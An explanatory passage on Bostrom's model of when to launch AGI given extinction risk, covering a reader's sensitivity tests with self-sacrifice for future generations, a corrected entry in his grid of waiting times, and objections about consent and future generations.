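The model would not postpone a launch forever, as one reader of Bostrom's forum version suspected it would. Planners who ran it again a year later would not get the same advice to wait, because the risk would have fallen in the meantime. But a weaker form of the objection holds once the model includes people's ages. Planners nine years from now would also count the children born since, who have low death rates, so they would want to wait about two years longer than today's planners would.

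### What a small sacrifice buys

Expected life changes slowly around the best launch date. With the world's actual ages and no discounting, an immediate launch at 20% risk gives an average of 1,120 years, and a launch after nine years gives the maximum of about 1,200. Any date between 5 and 15 years from now comes within about 2% of that maximum. The model therefore gives strong reasons to wait, but only weak reasons to prefer one year in that range to another.

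The reader who suspected an endless delay also used this flatness to test how much the results depend on people caring only about themselves. They rebuilt Bostrom's undiscounted model and assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%.

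Recomputing the example confirms the result. A 0.76% death rate also gives 11 years, but only by coincidence, since that calculation involves no sacrifice. If people accepted a 10% sacrifice in the age-structured version, they could wait about 24 years, by which time the risk would be below 2%.

The reader found that giving up 10% of life expectancy delays the launch by at least four years across all the combinations of risk and safety progress that Bostrom considers. Giving up half delays it by at least 28 years in every case. The reader admits that the method is crude, and the sacrifice achieves nothing when safety work makes no progress.

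While checking the code, the same reader found an error in Bostrom's grid of waiting times. For an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the grid gives 14.3 years. The formula gives

p* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.01005) = 69.3%,

and ln(0.95/0.693)/0.01005 = 31.4 years, so the reader is right. The 14.3 years is the correct answer for the neighbouring column, with an initial risk of 80%, so it looks like a copying mistake. It doesn't affect the formula or the other results.

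### Future generations

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's sums leave out consent and everyone who might be born later, and that they use a calculation of people's well-being in place of what people want. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that having children can partly make up for a person's own death but not for extinction.

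Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical position and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also notes that several of his earlier papers focused on future generations instead. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means his launch dates are only a partial answer.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes humanity's long-run point of view and finds that it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, while people who value only their own survival should accept more. From humanity's point of view, m0 in the launch rule is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, a successful launch ends the danger, and nobody discounts the future, the rule gives a wait of 29 years in the same example, until the risk from AI is below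 1%.
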